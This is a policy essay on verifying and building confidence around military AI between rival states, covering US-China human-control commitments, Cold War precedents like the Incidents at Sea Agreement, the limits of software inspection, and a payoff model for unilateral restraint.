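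The agreement is also easy to satisfy. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each attack. If one approval is enough, a general could approve a month-long bombing campaign in which software chose all 13,000 targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained which operations are "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance.

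Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations. He wants governments to work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. These scenarios would be a good subject for the next round of the US-China AI dialogue. The two governments scheduled that round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網.

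Chris McGuire, the former US official who favours AI in early warning, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He still sees the dialogue as a useful confidence-building measure because it could help both governments understand the risks.

### What confidence-building measures would reveal

Confidence-building measures help a suspicious government only if they let it observe something. Horowitz and Scharre proposed several for military AI in 2021, including an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems.

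Their model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. The two sides agreed to keep their ships at a safe distance, not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at each other, and to signal their intentions. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss violations.

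Similar rules for uncrewed boats might set a minimum distance from crewed ships and require a boat to answer a standard radio call. A rival could check compliance with its own radar and cameras, without seeing the software. By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a violation would suggest that the boats break the rules in less than 1% of encounters. This estimate would apply only to peacetime encounters like those already observed.

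Such rules would fill a gap. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, near the ship that had launched it. The United States said the drone was gathering ocean data and demanded it back, and China returned it five days later. Nobody was hurt, but an armed drone programmed to resist capture could have made the encounter much worse.

Marking would let a rival identify an autonomous machine. A boat, for example, could show a particular light or broadcast a code when no human was steering it. A patrol commander who saw the signal would know that a sudden turn might be a fault and that a warning shot might have no effect. However, the commander could not be sure the signal was true, because a light is easy to fake. Marking might also invite harassment, because sailors may be readier to ram a boat if they know it has no crew.

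Rival states that exchanged testing methods would learn which failures the other side looks for. If Chinese testers described how they check a targeting model in heavy rain and the Americans had never tried it, both countries would be safer. Sharing methods also reveals much less to an enemy than sharing results would. The exchange wouldn't show that either side uses its own methods before fielding a weapon. Inviting foreign officers to watch a trial would show more, although the host would choose which weapon to test and in what weather.

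A hotline lets a state hear a rival's explanation and see how quickly it came. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first one in 1963, after messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China refused.

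The message must also reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a scientific rocket for a missile launched from a submarine off Norway, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew. An AI incident channel run by finance officials could fail in the same way if its messages don't reach the officers who monitor for attacks.

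Rivals can combine these measures with direct contact. The United States and Russia set a close precedent for managing a shared software risk in late 1999, when both worried that computers misreading the year 2000 might disrupt their warning systems. Russian officers joined American officers at a base in Colorado over the New Year to watch the same warning data, and neither side had to hand over any code.

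The table compares what each measure would let a rival see.

| Measure | What a rival could observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Incident rules | Distance, manoeuvres and replies to signals | How the machine would behave in a war |
| Marking | Whether the owner says a human is in control | Whether that is true |
| Exchange of test practice | Methods, and perhaps a demonstration | Whether the owner uses them, and most results |
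| Hotline | An explanation and how fast it came | Whether the explanation is honest |

Incident rules are the best of these commitments because a rival can check compliance by itself. A hotline message is more convincing when the sender follows it with an action the rival can see. For example, a state that blames a malfunction could recall every boat of the same type to port.

### Checking software

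Cold War arms control relied on objects that were hard to hide and slow to replace. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. Deleting an AI program in front of an inspector would prove almost nothing, because its owner could have a copy elsewhere.

Cryptography can help inspectors check whether software has changed. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the string. Suppose two states agree that their armed patrol boats must wait for human approval before firing. Each deposits the hash of its approved software. An inspector who later boards a boat can recalculate the hash and compare it with the deposited one.

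But this would show only that an approved file is on the boat. The boat might be running a different one, and its owner could rig the computer to display the right answer. An approved file may also behave differently after someone changes a setting or its written instructions. An inspector would need much deeper access to the boat's computers to rule these out, and few navies would allow that because it could reveal how to defeat the weapon.

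Random inspections work well for objects but badly for software. If a tenth of a fleet of 300 boats carried a forbidden missile launcher, an inspector who examined 30 boats at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Removing the launchers would take days in a shipyard. If the boats carried forbidden software instead, an inspector who gave an hour's notice would probably find nothing, because the navy could replace the software in ten minutes and restore it that evening.

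The same speed makes honest compliance less reassuring. A state that has switched off its boats' ability to fire without human approval can switch it on again at the start of a crisis, whereas a state that has given up a class of missile needs months or years to rebuild it, and its rival may notice.

Agreements can limit hardware or the areas where weapons operate instead of software. Horowitz and Scharre suggested banning uncrewed platforms that carry nuclear weapons. A rival has a reasonable chance of noticing whether a bomber has a cockpit or a submarine has room for a crew. But Russia has already developed such a weapon, the Poseidon nuclear torpedo, and announced a test of it in October 2025. States could also keep autonomous weapons out of agreed areas, where patrols would detect any that entered.

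The submarine-tracking network is an intermediate case because outsiders can see the ships that lay its seabed sensors but not the model that combines the sensor readings. Two states could therefore agree not to lay sensors near each other's patrol areas. But satellites and oceanographic buoys have civilian uses, and an agreement that left them out would only slow the network down.

### Whether restraint pays without agreement

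If a government can't verify much of what its rivals do, it may conclude that restraint gives those rivals an advantage. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland reasoned similarly when they decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and they no longer thought it safe to give up a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine.

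The history of biological weapons is more mixed. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. The Soviet government signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme. Outsiders struggled to detect the expansion because vaccine research can look much the same, which made the ban almost as hard to verify as a limit on software. Yet Nixon had given up little, since the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons and its commanders had little use for biological ones.

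A simple model separates the two cases. Suppose a state adopts a safeguard that reduces its own accidents, which is worth *a* to it, and makes accidental clashes less likely, which is worth *b* to its rival. If only one state adopts the safeguard, the other gains a military advantage worth *c*. The table shows the result for a state choosing whether to adopt it.

| | The rival adopts it | The rival refuses |
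|---|---|---|
| **Adopt the safeguard** | *a* + *b* | *a* − *c* |
| **Refuse** | *b* + *c* | 0 |

A state that adopts the safeguard is better off by *a* − *c*, whatever its rival does. If *a* is larger than *c*, the state gains by adopting it even if the rival refuses. If *c* is larger, each side will be tempted to refuse, although both would be better off if both adopted it.

Suppose *a* is 3, *b* is 2 and *c* is 4. Mutual adoption gives each side 5, while cheating on a rival that complies gives 6. If discovery would end the agreement and leave the cheater with 0, a chance of detection above one in six makes cheating worse than complying on average. If *c* is 20, the chance must be above 77%. Weak verification may therefore be good enough for safeguards that a state gains little by skipping, but not for those whose omission could decide battles.

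The numbers are invented, and governments will disagree about *a* and *c* in practice, but the model is still useful for sorting proposals. Rigorous testing usually has a large *a*, because unreliable weapons harm the force that uses them, though *c* grows if a war is close and the tests are slow. Refusing to launch nuclear weapons on one system's alarm has an enormous *a*, and its *c* is small for a state with submarines that can retaliate days later.

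This probably explains why rivals have found human control over nuclear use the easiest limit to accept. Most of them would keep it anyway. A state that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first few minutes faces a larger *c*, which may be one reason Russia has been less forthcoming.

A navy that alone required human approval for every shot could lose a ship that had 40 seconds to stop a missile. Bessent argues more broadly that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He is right that some advantages matter, but a lead in capability doesn't require a government to skip the safeguards that protect its own forces.

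The tracking network is the hardest case, because what makes it useful in war also makes it dangerous. A state that gives it up loses a military advantage but gains some safety, because its rival has less reason to launch early, even if the rival promises nothing. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how likely the state thinks such a war is and how much a partly successful strike would help.

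A state can try restraint without committing to it permanently. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to respond, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither a treaty nor inspections backed these steps, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised. But the United States still had plenty of nuclear weapons, and Bush could have reversed much of what he announced. A navy could similarly keep its sensors away from a rival's patrol areas for a year, say so publicly, and watch whether the rival's missiles stay at a lower state of alert.
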